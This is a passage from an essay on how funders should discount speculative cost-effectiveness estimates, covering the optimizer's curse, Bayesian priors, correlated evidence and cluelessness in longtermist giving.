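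Karnofsky finds the result intuitive. In the comments on a follow-up, GiveWell's *Maximizing cost-effectiveness via critical inquiry*, he says that if he calculated that bed nets saved lives for a hundredth of a cent each, he would immediately suspect he had made a mistake.

### The optimizer's curse

Choosing among many estimates creates a related problem. Smith and Winkler (2006), in *The Optimizer's Curse*, showed that a decision-maker who picks the option with the highest estimated value should expect to be disappointed, even if each estimate is unbiased. This is because an option is more likely to be picked if its value has been overestimated.

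Their simplest case, which the Effective Altruism Forum quotes in its entry *Optimizer's curse*, has three options, each with a true value of zero. The estimates are independent and correct on average, and their errors have a standard deviation of one. The highest of the three estimates averages 0.85, so a decision-maker who picks that option expects 0.85 on average but gets zero.

If the standard deviation of the errors doubles, so does the average disappointment, to 1.7. Adding options also increases it, because each is another chance for a large lucky error. At the original standard deviation, the average disappointment is about 1.5 with ten equally worthless options and about 2.5 with a hundred. It is smaller when the options really differ in value, since an option that is much better than the others will usually have the highest estimate without a lucky error. Smith and Winkler's 2007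 correction replaced some of their published figures, which came from a faulty simulation, but confirmed this pattern.

A funder who picks the project with the highest estimate will also be biased towards speculative projects over well-studied ones, because speculative estimates have larger errors. Suppose ten health charities and ten speculative projects are all equally good, but the errors in their estimated value have a standard deviation of 0.1 for the charities and 5 for the speculative projects. A speculative project will almost always rank first, and its estimate will be too high by nearly 8 on average.

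Smith and Winkler's remedy, which they call "disciplined skepticism", is to adjust every estimate towards a prior before choosing. When all the estimates are equally noisy and share the same prior, the adjustment shrinks them all towards it by the same proportion, so the funder picks the same project but expects less from it. The ranking can change only when some estimates are noisier than others or the priors differ.

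### How fast the error grows

The mugger loses only if the error grows fast enough as the claim gets larger. The philosopher Toby Ord, a co-founder of the charity evaluator Giving What We Can, accepted that it should grow but doubted that it should grow as fast as the claim itself. He suggested half the claim, or its square root, as alternatives. With the same prior as before, the choice changes the adjusted value a great deal:

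| Standard deviation of the error | Claim of 1 | Claim of 10 | Claim of 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always 1 | 0.5 | 5 | 500 |
| Square root of the claim | 0.5 | 0.91 | 0.999 |
| Half the claim | 0.8 | 0.38 | 0.004 |
| Equal to the claim | 0.5 | 0.10 | 0.001 |

If the error is half the claim, large claims are still worth almost nothing after adjustment. If the error is the square root of the claim, the adjusted value keeps rising with the claim but never passes 1, so the mugger can't gain unlimited influence over the funder. If the error stays the same size, the adjusted value rises without limit and the mugger can gain that influence again.

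Karnofsky defended the assumption that an estimate's error grows in proportion to its size. He thought that in a back-of-the-envelope calculation, the chance that the right answer is zero or less should stay roughly constant however large the estimate is, which requires the error to be proportional. That seems sensible for a calculation that multiplies several guesses, since a larger answer doesn't make any of the guesses better. The assumption would fit a large figure from a good trial poorly, and he didn't intend it for that case. He also noted that a large estimate would be more credible if a second, independent estimate agreed with it.

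Ron Noble, another commenter, thought the model had an absurd consequence. If the error is as large as the claim and equally likely in both directions, the better a charity looks, the more seriously the funder must consider that it might be the worst ever. Karnofsky replied that this is true of a normal distribution but not of a lognormal one, in which the logarithm of the value is normally distributed, so the value is always positive.

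Yudkowsky made a different objection on LessWrong. In one of the 2011 examples, the estimate is 10 and its error has a standard deviation of 1, so the adjusted value is 5. That is five standard deviations from both the prior and the estimate, so neither gives it any real support. Yudkowsky said that someone in this position should admit confusion, since the prior and the evidence can't both be right. Other readers replied that the charts were only meant to illustrate the formula. Still, a funder who faces such a conflict in practice would do better to look for the mistake than to average the two.

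### Thin and heavy tails

The prior matters even more than the error. A normal distribution has thin tails, so values far from the average are extremely improbable. Carl Shulman, commenting on the follow-up post in November 2011, pointed out that under a normal prior a charity has a chance of one in tens of thousands of being more than four standard deviations better than the median, and one in hundreds of billions of being more than seven better. Yet vaccination in poor countries seems to save lives hundreds of times more cheaply than typical charitable spending on saving lives in rich countries.

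Someone who really held a normal prior could never learn that some work does much more good than typical spending. However good the evidence, a hoax or a systematic error would always be a more likely explanation. Even in hindsight, that person would have to deny that smallpox vaccination or Norman Borlaug's work on high-yield crops did that much good.

Shulman then applied the prior to extinction, in what he called the "Charity Doomsday Argument":

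1. If humanity has a reasonable chance of building a lasting, advanced civilisation, some projects have been immensely cost-effective. For example, a few million dollars a year over a couple of decades paid for astronomers to find and track 90% of the asteroids as large as the one that killed the dinosaurs.
2. On a normal or lognormal prior, almost certainly no project is immensely cost-effective.
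3. So humanity is almost certainly heading for early extinction, stagnation or some other cramped future.

A prior based on a hunch about charities should not be enough to predict the fate of civilisation. Shulman added that people with such a prior who saw spacecraft settling the galaxy would have to conclude that they had gone mad or that someone was faking the evidence.

Karnofsky agreed that a normal prior over lives saved is unreasonable. He had chosen it to keep the illustration simple, and thought a lognormal prior was quite defensible and would lead to similar conclusions. A commenter, Guy Srinivasan, found that Amodei's write-up had confused the mean of a lognormal distribution with its median. When Srinivasan redid the calculation, however, very noisy estimates still rarely produced large adjusted values.

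But switching to logarithms makes the assumption about errors harder to defend. People usually express the roughness of such an estimate as a factor, saying it could be ten times too high or too low, whatever its size. If that factor stays at ten and the prior has a similar spread, the formula halves the exponent of the claim. At the median, a project claimed to be a million times as good as a typical one is then estimated to be a thousand times as good, and one claimed to be a trillion times as good is estimated to be a million times as good. Larger claims therefore still count for more, despite the severe discount.

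Priors with heavier tails give a large claim still more weight. Suppose that, for any X, every project worth X times a typical grant comes with a claim that it is worth that much, and so does one in a hundred worthless projects. If the prior chance that a project is worth X is 1/X², a claim of a million has about one chance in ten billion of being true and an expected value of about 0.0001 typical grants. Larger claims have even lower expected values. If the prior chance is 1/√X instead, a claim of a million has about one chance in 11 of being true and an expected value of about 90,000. A claim of a trillion has an expected value of about a hundred million.

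Karnofsky thought the crucial question was whether the prior chance of having an impact of at least X falls faster than X rises. It does in the first of these examples but not in the second. He admitted he hadn't proved that his conclusions hold whenever the chance falls fast enough. He also thought that any prior where the chance doesn't fall fast enough would have strange implications of its own, including vulnerability to the mugger.

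A reader on LessWrong pointed out that a one-in-10,000 chance that the heavy-tailed prior is right may be enough for it to determine the estimate, because the thin-tailed prior contributes practically nothing when the claim is sufficiently huge. In the 1/√X example, multiplying by one in 10,000 still leaves a claim of a trillion worth about 10,000 typical grants. Beckstead and Thomas found the same problem with giving fanaticism a little credence.

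Other readers objected that a project to deflect an asteroid either saves the world or does nothing, so its outcomes don't follow a bell curve. Karnofsky replied that his distributions describe uncertainty about a project's expected value, and that the funder may be very unsure how much a project changes the probability of disaster. He added that the adjustment should be smaller for well-understood risks. Asteroids should therefore need a smaller adjustment than dangers from future technologies.

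Beckstead, who also commented on the follow-up, thought Karnofsky's prior was fairly reasonable for health charities in poor countries, where funders already know something about the range of results. He was very sceptical that the prior could show that work on existential risk is less cost-effective, and saw no reason to be shocked if people's actions had some very small effect on the risk of extinction. Karnofsky answered that many actions would have looked enormously valuable in a rough calculation, and few had worked out. His prior was narrow enough that he would substantially discount a claim such as a "1% chance of saving the world".

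I think Shulman is right to reject the normal prior, because history contains successes that would be practically impossible if it were correct. But that doesn't tell a funder how heavy the prior's tail should be, which determines whether an enormous estimate should get a lot of weight or almost none. Karnofsky's observation about failed projects is relevant evidence, although he gave no count of them.

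### Planning for one's own mistakes

Russell's dialogue about the mugger applies a similar adjustment to probabilities. Pascal asks how often he misjudges a stranger's honesty, rather than how much good a typical action does, and plans his response before he meets the next mugger.

In the simplest case, half of all muggers have a 10^-16 chance of being honest, given how they look, and the other half have a 10^-20 chance. Pascal can't tell the two groups apart, so whatever he guesses, the average chance is about 5 × 10^-17. Each mugger offers enough happy days that, by Pascal's guess, the offer is worth 1.5 days, while the wallet is worth one. If Pascal guesses 10^-16, the mugger offers 1.5 × 10^16 days. At the average chance of honesty, that offer is worth only 0.75 days, so Pascal should plan to refuse it. If he guesses 10^-20, the mugger offers 10,000 times as many days. That offer is worth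 about 7,500 days, so Pascal should plan to accept it. He therefore turns away muggers who seem relatively honest and gives his wallet to those who seem especially dishonest.

Russell also explains why honest guesses about tiny probabilities tend to be too high on average. Suppose the true probability is 10^-15, and a guesser is equally likely to say 10^-16, 10^-15 or 10^-14. The guesser is as likely to be ten times too low as ten times too high, but the average guess is 3.7 × 10^-15, nearly four times the true value. A funder who multiplies such guesses by a huge number of lives will therefore overestimate the value of long shots on average, even when nobody is trying to exploit the funder.

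In a more realistic model, Pascal's prior for the probability of honesty centres on 10^-16 with a standard deviation of two orders of magnitude, and his guesses have errors of three orders of magnitude. Russell concludes that Pascal should divide a guess of 10^-12 by 225, so he should reject an offer with an apparent hundredfold return but not one with an apparent thousandfold return. He should multiply a guess of 10^-20 by about 1,500.

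These factors appear to contain an error. When a probability is uncertain by several orders of magnitude, its mean is far above its median because rare high values dominate the average. With the full correction for this, a guess of 10^-12 should rise by a factor of about 2.6, and only guesses above roughly 4 × 10^-12 should fall. A guess of 10^-10 should fall by a factor of about 9, rather than the roughly 5,000 Russell gives. Planning ahead therefore protects Pascal much less than the published figures suggest.

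### Where the prior comes from

BeerAdvocate knows the average rating of its beers, but a funder considering a deworming charity doesn't have an equivalent average, whether the comparison is with other deworming charities, all health charities or all charitable spending. Karnofsky therefore relies on an intuitive prior. He thinks he draws on far more experience than he could write down, and that an explicit formula would leave out so much of it that the result would be less accurate. He admits that people can also use intuition as an excuse to believe what they want.

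Christian Smith, a former GiveWell research analyst, criticised this approach in a 2019 essay that also appears as Coverage Critic's *The Optimizer’s Curse & Wrong-Way Reductions*. He accepts that the optimizer's curse is a serious problem for funders but denies that Bayesian adjustment solves it in most of the cases they care about. The adjustment would work for an organisation with long, precisely measured records of its estimates and results, but most philanthropic programmes have no such records, and for new causes nobody has had the chance to collect them.

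Smith borrows the term "wrong-way reduction" from the writer David Chapman. It means replacing a hard problem with a simple method that needs something people don't have. Luke Muehlhauser's 2011 post *The Optimizer's Curse and How to Beat It* called the Bayesian solution "straightforward", but Smith thinks it is straightforward only once someone has supplied the prior. As an example, he tries to estimate the chance that someone will develop computer emulations of whole human brains in his lifetime. He first thinks of one in 10,000, then one in 100, and settles on one in 1,000 as a compromise. An adjustment that starts from such a number may look rigorous even though the number is a hunch.

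Smith also finds Karnofsky's position odd, because anyone who can describe a prior, however poorly justified, can put it into the formula. If Karnofsky can't, Smith suspects that he has no prior in the mathematical sense and is recommending ordinary critical thinking. Amodei had said something similar in 2011, writing that he intended the mathematics to show that unadjusted estimates mislead, and that using it for precise calculations would be much harder.

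Some readers told Smith that his advice to consider several models sounded much like Karnofsky's case for weighing perspectives. Smith said he mostly agreed with Karnofsky on that, but still had serious reservations about how GiveWell and others made decisions in practice. One reader worried more about funders who didn't quantify anything, and Smith conceded that there might be too much quantification in some areas and too little in others.

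Karnofsky's original post provides a stronger reply. A funder who refuses to choose a prior and takes the estimate literally is acting as if every value, however extreme, had been equally plausible beforehand. Smith doesn't recommend that either, but his objection doesn't settle how large the discount should be.

Statisticians can sometimes get a prior from the estimates themselves. *The optimizer's curse* (2026), a post on the statistician Andrew Gelman's blog, notes that Smith and Winkler's paper uses hierarchical Bayesian analysis, in which the spread across a group of estimates helps to show how much the true values vary. A funder could learn a good deal this way from estimates for a hundred vaccination programmes, each with a known margin of error. But the spread across a hundred guesses about preventing extinction could be entirely error, and there are no measured results to distinguish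 error from real differences.

Even a rough prior can help people see what they disagree about. David Barry, a commenter on the 2011 post, took a published estimate of about $100 per life saved for charities treating schistosomiasis, a parasitic disease, and assumed that it was in the top 5% for cost-effectiveness. The prior expectation was then about $4,500 per life if the middle 95% of charities differed by a factor of 10,000, and about $260 if they differed by a factor of ten. Barry later noticed that he had forgotten to adjust the $100 estimate, and Karnofsky worried that the exercise distracted from the quality of the evidence. But the exercise turned a vague dispute into a question about how much health charities vary, which researchers can investigate.

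## Combining many weakly correlated considerations

Karnofsky's 2011 formula combines one estimate with one prior. A funder deciding on a grant usually has more evidence, such as the opinions of two or three advisers, the record of similar projects, the interest of other funders, and a rough calculation of the project's value. None of these would justify the grant alone. The strength of their combined support depends mostly on how independent they are of each other.

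### Six weak arguments about earnings

In 2013 Jonah Sinick, a mathematician and former GiveWell research analyst, argued that people should rely less on one relatively strong argument and more on many weak, independent arguments. Karnofsky acknowledges a substantial overlap with this idea in his 2014 GiveWell post on the two procedures. Sinick had previously looked for strong arguments, such as one for or against funding work on risks from AI. That required a view on what kind of AI people would build by default, and his view changed often and by a lot as he learned more. Some other people's opinions on hard questions held up better against new evidence. He concluded that these people were relying on many weak arguments, including some he would have thought too weak to mention.

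His main example is the claim that, on average, studying a quantitative subject at university raises a person's expected earnings. He gave six arguments for it:

1. Graduates in subjects such as engineering, computer science and finance earn more than most others.
2. Outside medicine, law and management, the best-known highly paid jobs are in finance and software, and they require quantitative skills.
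3. Quantitative courses attract intelligent students, so taking one signals intelligence to employers.
4. Quantitative subjects test students' beliefs more objectively, which probably makes them more capable in general.
5. Conventional wisdom supports the claim.
6. Sinick knew many clever people who enjoy attacking conventional wisdom, and he had never heard any of them attack this part of it.

Each argument has an obvious reply. For instance, the graduates might have earned more anyway, and the jobs might need only school mathematics. Sinick supposed that each reply had a 50% chance of defeating its argument. If the replies are independent, the chance that all six succeed is (1/2)^6, or about 1.6%. They aren't fully independent, because the worry that harder courses lead to lower grades counts against two of the arguments, so he was about 90% confident in the claim. He thought that four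 to eight independent weak arguments could generally support a confident judgement, and that people could keep track of that many.

The 1.6% is the chance that none of the arguments survives. It isn't the chance that the claim is false, because a single surviving weak argument could still leave the claim in doubt. But a more careful calculation gives a similar answer. If six independent arguments each double the odds that the claim is true, together they multiply the odds by 64. Someone who started at even odds would end up about 98% confident.

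### Cheap arguments and shared causes

One reader objected that people can easily find weak arguments for anything they already believe, whereas wanting a conclusion to be true doesn't make it easier to prove rigorously. An argument supports a claim only if people are more likely to find it when the claim is true than when it is false. If an enthusiastic funder would find eight arguments for a project whether or not it was worth funding, finding them shouldn't change the odds that it is.

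Sinick thought this was a real problem but a smaller one than it appears. He recommended listing the weak arguments on both sides and, when the stakes are high, asking opponents for theirs. He also suggested writing down four to eight things one would expect to see if the claim were true, then checking them. This helps because the person commits to the tests before seeing the results.

The same reader pointed out that people surrounded by supporters of one side mostly hear that side's arguments, and that apparently separate arguments often share a method, a source or an assumption. Sinick accepted both points as serious weaknesses, and said it was better to use weak and strong arguments together than to use weak ones alone. He gave his own example of a venture capitalist with four reasons to back a start-up: the sector is growing, colleagues like it, the business plan looks good, and impressive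 people are joining. If the sector is in a bubble, the bubble explains all four reasons, so together they provide little evidence about whether the start-up will succeed.

Commenting on Karnofsky's post, Helen Toner raised the related concern that someone who answers each refutation with a new argument may be rationalising rather than weighing many perspectives. Karnofsky admitted that he often mistakes each for the other. Beckstead worried about rationalising this way himself, since a person with ten arguments can always dismiss the loss of one. He advised people to re-examine their other arguments whenever one is badly weakened. This is especially sensible when the arguments share a source, because the flaw in the first may also affect the rest.

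### How correlation limits the evidence

Suppose a funder has n equally informative considerations, and the errors of any two have a correlation of r. If r is 0, one consideration being misleading tells the funder nothing about the others. If r is 1, they all mislead together. The n considerations are then worth as much as this number of independent ones:

effective number = n ÷ (1 + (n − 1) × r)

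The formula follows from how errors average out. If each consideration has an error variance of σ², the variance of their average is

r × σ² + (1 − r) × σ² ÷ n

The second term shrinks as the funder adds considerations, but the first stays the same. *Dealing with Expert Bias in Collective Decision-Making* (2021) describes the first term as a constant penalty for correlation, however many experts join the group. The effective number of considerations therefore never exceeds 1/r. At a correlation of 0.1, a funder can never have more evidence than ten independent considerations would provide, and at 0.5 the limit is two.

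Kahn (2012), in *A Generative Bayesian Model for Aggregating Experts' Probabilities*, derives the same number for experts who give probabilities on a yes-or-no question. In his model, the funder adds the logarithms of the odds and divides the total by 1 + (n − 1) × r, where r is the correlation that remains once the true answer is fixed. Good considerations tend to agree because each tends to point to the true answer, and that agreement shouldn't reduce their weight.

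Now suppose eight considerations each favour a project by 2 to 1, and the funder started at even odds:

| Correlation | Effective number | Combined odds | Probability that the project is good |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 8 | 256 to 1 | 99.6% |
| 0.1 | 4.7 | 26 to 1 | 96% |
| 0.5 | 1.8 | 3.4 to 1 | 77% |
| 1 | 1 | 2 to 1 | 67% |

A correlation of only 0.1 cuts the odds to about a tenth of what they would be if the considerations were independent. At a correlation of 0.5, even a thousand considerations would leave the odds just below 4 to 1. Sinick's confidence of about 90% also fits the formula. If each of his six arguments is worth 2 to 1 and their correlation is 0.2, their effective number is 3, which gives odds of 8 to 1, or a probability of 89%.

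Correlation also determines whether the combined probability should be more extreme than the individual ones. Suppose two well-calibrated advisers start from even odds, and one concludes that a project has a 70% chance of working while the other concludes 80%. If their errors are independent, Kahn's formula gives a combined probability of 90%, higher than either estimate, because each adviser has evidence that the other lacks. If the correlation is 0.95, the formula gives 76%, because they are mostly reporting the same evidence.

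Clemen and Winkler (1985), in *Limits for the Precision and Value of Information from Dependent Sources*, likewise found that a set of dependent sources is equivalent to a smaller number of independent ones. So a funder often gains more by looking somewhere new than by asking another person in the same circle. With eight considerations, each worth 2 to 1 and correlated at 0.5, adding a ninth of the same kind raises the odds from 3.43 to 3.48. Adding an independent consideration of the same strength would double them to almost 7.

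### Overlap among a funder's sources

Many of a funder's considerations may come from the same few people and papers. Two advisers who have never met might both base their view of a risk on the same influential estimate. *Learning of Optimal Forecast Aggregation in Partial Evidence Environments* (2018) gives the examples of two weather forecasters who use readings from the same instrument and political experts who judge candidates by the same public facts.

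Another problem is that advisers talk to each other. *Combining Combined Forecasts* (2024) models experts who exchange forecasts before reporting to a decision-maker who can't see who has talked to whom. Depending on the pattern of conversations, averaging their final forecasts can work less well than averaging their initial ones. For example, if two advisers have moved towards a third's opinion, a funder who averages all three gives the third extra weight. Another foundation's support for the project adds little evidence if that foundation consulted the same three people.

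People who never speak to each other can still share a mistaken assumption. The Effective Altruism Forum's entry *Model uncertainty* gives the example of the 2007 financial crisis. Before the crisis, many financial firms based their investments on models that assumed economic stability, so agreement between the models didn't protect the firms when that assumption failed. Similarly, several calculations of the value of preventing extinction could agree because they all assume that survival leads to a good future.

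One partial remedy is to ask advisers for their reasons as well as their verdicts. *Tell Me Why* (Srinivasan, Karger and colleagues, 2025) models each expert's opinion as a sum of pieces of information, some of which other experts share. A listener who hears only the experts' conclusions can't tell which pieces have already been counted, but one who also hears their explanations can identify what is new and add only that. Writing a good explanation takes effort, so the paper also proposes a payment scheme that ignores any report without one.

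When the considerations fall into separate groups, the funder can average within each group and then combine the groups. If eight considerations consist of two sets of four near-copies, the funder has about two independent considerations. At 2 to 1 each, these give odds of about 4 to 1, compared with 256 to 1 if all eight were independent.

Measuring the correlations is much harder. *Sample Complexity of Forecast Aggregation* (2022) finds that the number of past cases needed to learn a near-optimal pooling rule grows exponentially with the number of experts when their information can overlap in any way. If their information is independent given the truth, the number of cases needed doesn't depend on the number of experts. Funders of work to prevent extinction have no past cases in which they learned whether a project prevented it, so they have to guess the correlation, and the table shows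 how much depends on that guess.

When the amount of overlap is unclear, assuming too much is usually safer than assuming too little. Kahn simulated groups of up to ten experts with correlations of 0, 0.2 and 0.5. Treating the experts as independent worked as well as the best method when they were independent, but its accuracy fell sharply as the correlation and the number of experts increased. A plain average of their probabilities did worse than the best method at low correlations and about as well at 0.5. Averaging discards some evidence when the experts are independent, but it doesn't greatly inflate confidence when ten experts all rely on the same fact.

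### Karnofsky's formal model

A count of arguments for and against doesn't give the funder an estimate of a project's value. In *Modeling Extreme Model Uncertainty*, Karnofsky tries to combine several estimates. Each model gives an estimate, e, of the expected value of an action. He then imagines improving the model by adding whatever is missing and correcting its mistakes, and asks how far the estimate might move. The standard deviation of that movement is u, the model's uncertainty. If the possible movements are normally distributed, the combined estimate is

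combined value = (e₁/u₁² + … + eₙ/uₙ²) ÷ (1/u₁² + … + 1/uₙ²)

This extends the 2011 formula to more than two models, again weighting each by the inverse of its variance. One model can be the prior, and the others might be the record of similar projects or expert opinion.

Karnofsky (2014), in *Worked example of the framework used in "Modeling Extreme Model Uncertainty"*, applies the idea to Alice, who is considering investing $1,000 in her friend Bob's plan to build a smartphone operating system. She estimates that Bob has a one-in-10,000 chance of building a company worth $20 billion, which makes her stake worth $20,000. But this is guesswork, and she can easily imagine that the right figure is $20 or $20 million. She gets a figure of about $1,454 from the record of similar investors, and one of $500 from the opinions of two more pessimistic friends.

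Jacob Steinhardt, who helped Karnofsky with the mathematics, gave each model a long-tailed probability distribution and combined the three by taking the geometric mean of their densities. The combined distribution has a median of $960. If Alice's own calculation gave $10^50 but became correspondingly more uncertain, the median would fall to $896. If the calculation were instead solid enough to make her 80% sure that the true figure was at least $10,000, the median would rise to $6,569. In this example, the median depends far more on how reliable the optimistic model is than on how high its estimate is.

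In July 2014, after criticism from the mathematician Owen Cotton-Barratt, Karnofsky noted that his example uses medians. This matters because expected value is a mean, and a small chance of an enormous return can raise the mean while leaving the median almost unchanged. But the means Karnofsky supplied followed the same pattern. The combined mean was $5,289 in the original case, $5,310 with the $10^50 claim and $11,674 with the more solid calculation.

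The second qualification, from October 2014, is that the formula assumes the models' errors are uncorrelated. Cotton-Barratt had asked what happens when someone with two models, A and B, adds a slight variation on A. The funder learns almost nothing from the addition, but two of the three models now support A's conclusion. Karnofsky agreed that assuming independence "isn't right" and exaggerates what each extra model adds. Colin Rust, another commenter, then supplied a formula that accounts for the correlations. Suppose the three models are equally uncertain, the two versions of A have a correlation of 0.9, and B is uncorrelated with both. Rust's formula then gives the two versions of A a combined weight of 51%, compared with 67% under the original formula.

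Taking the geometric mean of three identical distributions returns the same distribution, whereas multiplying them would count the same information three times. But Cotton-Barratt also pointed out that taking the geometric mean of a sensible distribution and an almost flat one produces a heavier tail than the sensible one had, which can raise the mean enormously. Including a very uncertain model can therefore distort the result, and Karnofsky accepted that there were exceptions to the pattern.

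### Noisy measurements and rival hypotheses

Beckstead asked why Karnofsky hadn't used the more familiar method, which is to give each model a probability of being right and average their estimates using those probabilities. The two methods can differ enormously. Suppose a funder is 99% confident in a model that says a million-dollar project saves 100 lives, and gives 1% to a model that says it saves 10^8. Averaging by probability gives

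0.99 × 100 + 0.01 × 10^8 = 1,000,099 lives

Almost all of this comes from the model the funder thinks is probably wrong. The funder would have to reduce that model's probability to about one in a million to bring the project below the 220 lives the vaccines would save. Suppose instead that the funder weights each model by the inverse of its variance, and that each model's uncertainty is as large as its estimate. The second model then gets a trillionth of the first's weight, and the combined estimate is just over 100 lives, so the funder chooses the vaccines.

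Alice's investment shows the same gap. Her first model has such a long tail that Karnofsky reported a mean of about $156 billion for it. If she gave each of her three models a one-third chance of being right, the average would be about $52 billion, roughly ten million times the mean from Steinhardt's method.

The right rule depends on what the models disagree about. If three scales weigh the same parcel, each reading is the true weight plus some error. A precise scale's reading should count for more than an imprecise one's, and a wild reading from a bad scale should hardly move the estimate. Inverse-variance weighting is designed for this case. A painting that might be an original or a copy is different. Suppose copies sell for $500, give or take $50, originals sell for $10 million, give or take $3 million, and there is a 1% chance that this one is an original. Averaging by probability gives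 a value of about $100,000. Inverse-variance weighting gives about $500, only because the price of copies is easier to predict. This is a mistake because the price of an original isn't a noisy measurement of the value of a copy.

Karnofsky accepted that Beckstead's method would be right for rival models when exactly one of them is true. He thought that real decisions more often involve several overlapping ways of looking at the same question, as when one person considers both a calculation and a track record. Cotton-Barratt had already pointed out that both methods rest on inaccurate assumptions, since no model is entirely correct and different models don't provide fully independent information. He added that if two models give very different answers with similar confidence, one of them is probably badly wrong, and the truth is unlikely to lie in between.

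Beckstead's own test case shows how the inverse-variance formula can go wrong. One model estimates a value of 1,000 with an uncertainty of 10, and another estimates 10,000 with an uncertainty of 100. The formula gives 1,089, although the second model practically rules out anything below 9,000. Karnofsky found this reasonable because the first model rules out values near 10,000 even more firmly. But Yudkowsky's objection to the 2011 example applies even more strongly here, since 1,089 is about nine standard deviations from the first estimate and 89 from the second. Until the funder finds the error, it is better to treat the models as competing alternatives.

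A calculation about extinction contains both kinds of disagreement. Two advisers who estimate how much a grant would lower the risk are trying to measure the same quantity, so inverse-variance weighting suits their estimates, preferably on a logarithmic scale and with an allowance for overlap. The size of the future is more like the painting, because humanity might stay on Earth for a million years or settle the galaxy, and these are rival possibilities. A funder who gives settlement a 1% chance can't discard it just because its population is hard to estimate. These calculations produce such large values mainly because of possibilities like settlement, so Karnofsky's formula is a poor reason to dismiss them.

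The 1% may still be a bad estimate. Being unsure of it isn't enough to justify a discount, since a funder who thinks the right probability is equally likely to be 0.1% or 1.9% should still use 1%. But if 1% was just the smallest number that felt modest, it is probably too high, and the funder should correct it before averaging, using whatever evidence there is about similar claims. Karnofsky's position is compatible with this. He would pay $1 for a reliable 10/N chance of saving N lives, however large N is, but would refuse to pay a stranger who merely claims to offer one.

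### Whether a project helps, and by how much

Sinick's six arguments are about whether studying a quantitative subject raises earnings, not by how much. Many of a funder's considerations are similar. An adviser's approval, a competent team and a sensible plan all suggest that a project would reduce the risk of extinction, but they fit a reduction of 10^-8 about as well as one of 10^-14.

Suppose a project will either lower the probability of extinction by d or, if it backfires, raise it by d. If the odds that it helps are 3.4 to 1, the expected reduction is about 0.55 × d. At 256 to 1, it is 0.99 × d. Removing all the correlation between the eight considerations therefore less than doubles the project's expected value, whereas reasonable people can disagree about d by a factor of a million. The considerations matter more when the funder has no idea whether the project would help or harm.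 The expected reduction is zero at even odds, so considerations that shift the odds to 3.4 to 1 give the project a positive expected value, and considerations that shift them to 1 to 2 make it harmful in expectation.

Counting considerations is also risky when a funder compares causes. Beckstead imagined rating charities on the quality of their programme and organisation, their room for more funding and how well they monitor their results. An excellently run opera charity could beat an average vaccination charity on everything except programme quality, but what the programme achieves surely matters most. Karnofsky thought his rule largely avoided this problem, because it allows an argument to count for more when the stakes are high and the evidence is reasonably solid.

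A funder can make some considerations more informative by asking directly about the size of a project's effect. An adviser who would support a project only if it cut the risk by at least one in a billion gives the funder much more information than one who just approves of it. The answer will still be a guess, but the funder can compare it with other people's guesses about the same quantity and ask each person how they reached their number.

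## Rules for unknown probabilities and values without a common scale

A funder can average 0.1% and 1.9% to get 1% only if they know how likely each figure is to be right, and for many projects against extinction nobody does. One adviser may have a decent argument for 0.1% and another for 1.9%, with no evidence of how the arguments compare. Some philosophers think that a funder in this position shouldn't settle on a single number. They use imprecise probabilities, which represent a person's uncertainty by a set of probability functions. Each function gives a probability to every possibility, and the set contains all the functions that the evidence leaves open.

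Suppose a million-dollar project against engineered pandemics either works, cutting the probability of extinction by 10^-8, or backfires, raising it by the same amount. With 10^16 future people, that means a gain or a loss of a hundred million lives. The funder's set includes an optimistic function, on which the project has a 60% chance of working, and a pessimistic one, on which it has a 45% chance:

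optimistic: 0.60 × 10^8 − 0.40 × 10^8 = 20 million lives gained

pessimistic: 0.45 × 10^8 − 0.55 × 10^8 = 10 million lives lost

If the funder ignores indirect effects, a million dollars spent on vaccines saves 220 lives under both functions. The project is therefore better than the vaccines under the optimistic function and worse under the pessimistic one. Unless the funder has a reason to favour one function, neither option ranks above the other.

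The two options aren't exactly equal in value, either. If they were, saving one more child would make the vaccines better. But the vaccines could save a million people and still be worse on the optimistic function.

### Simple and complex cluelessness

Greaves's *Cluelessness* (2016) starts from an old worry that nobody can tell which actions have the best consequences, because every action has effects that continue forever. Helping an old lady across the road delays her and other people by a few seconds, which changes which children some of them conceive, and so everything those children do. The actual effects are unlikely to cancel out, since the sum of many independent gains and losses tends to get further from zero as their number grows.

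The unforeseeable long-term effects of helping an old lady cancel in expectation. For every story in which helping her leads to a murderous dictator in the 22nd century, there is an equally plausible story in which not helping her does. Someone who gives the two stories equal probability can ignore both. Greaves calls this simple cluelessness and thinks it is harmless.

Complex cluelessness arises when people have some reason to think that one option's long-run effects would be much better, some reason to think the opposite, and no clear way to weigh these reasons. Greaves's example is giving away bed nets. Saving children affects the size of the population, and there are serious arguments both that a larger population would be good and that it would be bad. Foreign money for health care may also weaken the pressure on governments to provide it. These arguments aren't symmetrical, so a donor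 can't assume that they cancel out.

*Maximal cluelessness* (Mogensen, 2019) compares the Against Malaria Foundation, which saved a young child's life for about $4,500 by GiveWell's 2018 estimate, with the Make-A-Wish Foundation, which spends about $7,500 to give a seriously ill child a special experience. The paper uses the maximality rule, which permits an option unless some alternative has a higher expected value on every probability function in the set.

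Mogensen points out that studies disagree about whether falling child mortality makes populations grow or shrink. A larger population might do more damage to the environment, but it might also produce more inventions. Either effect could slightly change the risk of extinction, and on Bostrom's figures even a tiny change outweighs a child's life. Mogensen therefore thinks a reasonable donor's set of probability functions will include one on which Make-A-Wish does more good, in which case the maximality rule permits giving to either charity.

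*Bracketing Cluelessness* (Kollin, Clifton and colleagues, 2025) illustrates this with made-up numbers. The nets are worth 10 to the child they save, and the wish is worth 1 to the child who receives it. The future is worth −100 if humanity runs out of resources and 50 if it doesn't. The chance of running out is 30% if the donor pays for the wish, but anywhere from 30% to 80% if the donor pays for nets. The total expected value is then 6 for the wish and between −60 and 15 for the nets.

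Mogensen notes that funders also have to judge projects against extinction by intuitive guesses, which have a poor record where people can check them. He doubts that the maximality rule would ever require a funder to choose such a project. But he admits that he can't prove that a reasonable donor's set of probabilities must be wide enough to support this, and he doesn't insist that the rule is correct. He is inclined to believe the usual rankings of charities, though he doesn't know how to defend them.

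Part of Mogensen's conclusion also depends on how permissive the rule is. A stricter rule permits only options that rank first under at least one function. Someone who thinks population growth is disastrous would presumably do better to fund family planning than to grant wishes, so Make-A-Wish might never rank first. Mogensen accepts this, but wonders whether anyone can identify a family-planning programme with well-supported benefits and no serious side effects.

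### Why weighing perspectives has the same trouble

Weighing perspectives may not avoid these problems, even though the cap stops a guess about the distant future from outweighing a good trial. The trial shows only that the vaccines save children, not that they do more good overall than some other grant. That broader conclusion isn't robust in Karnofsky's sense if learning more about population growth could easily reverse it.

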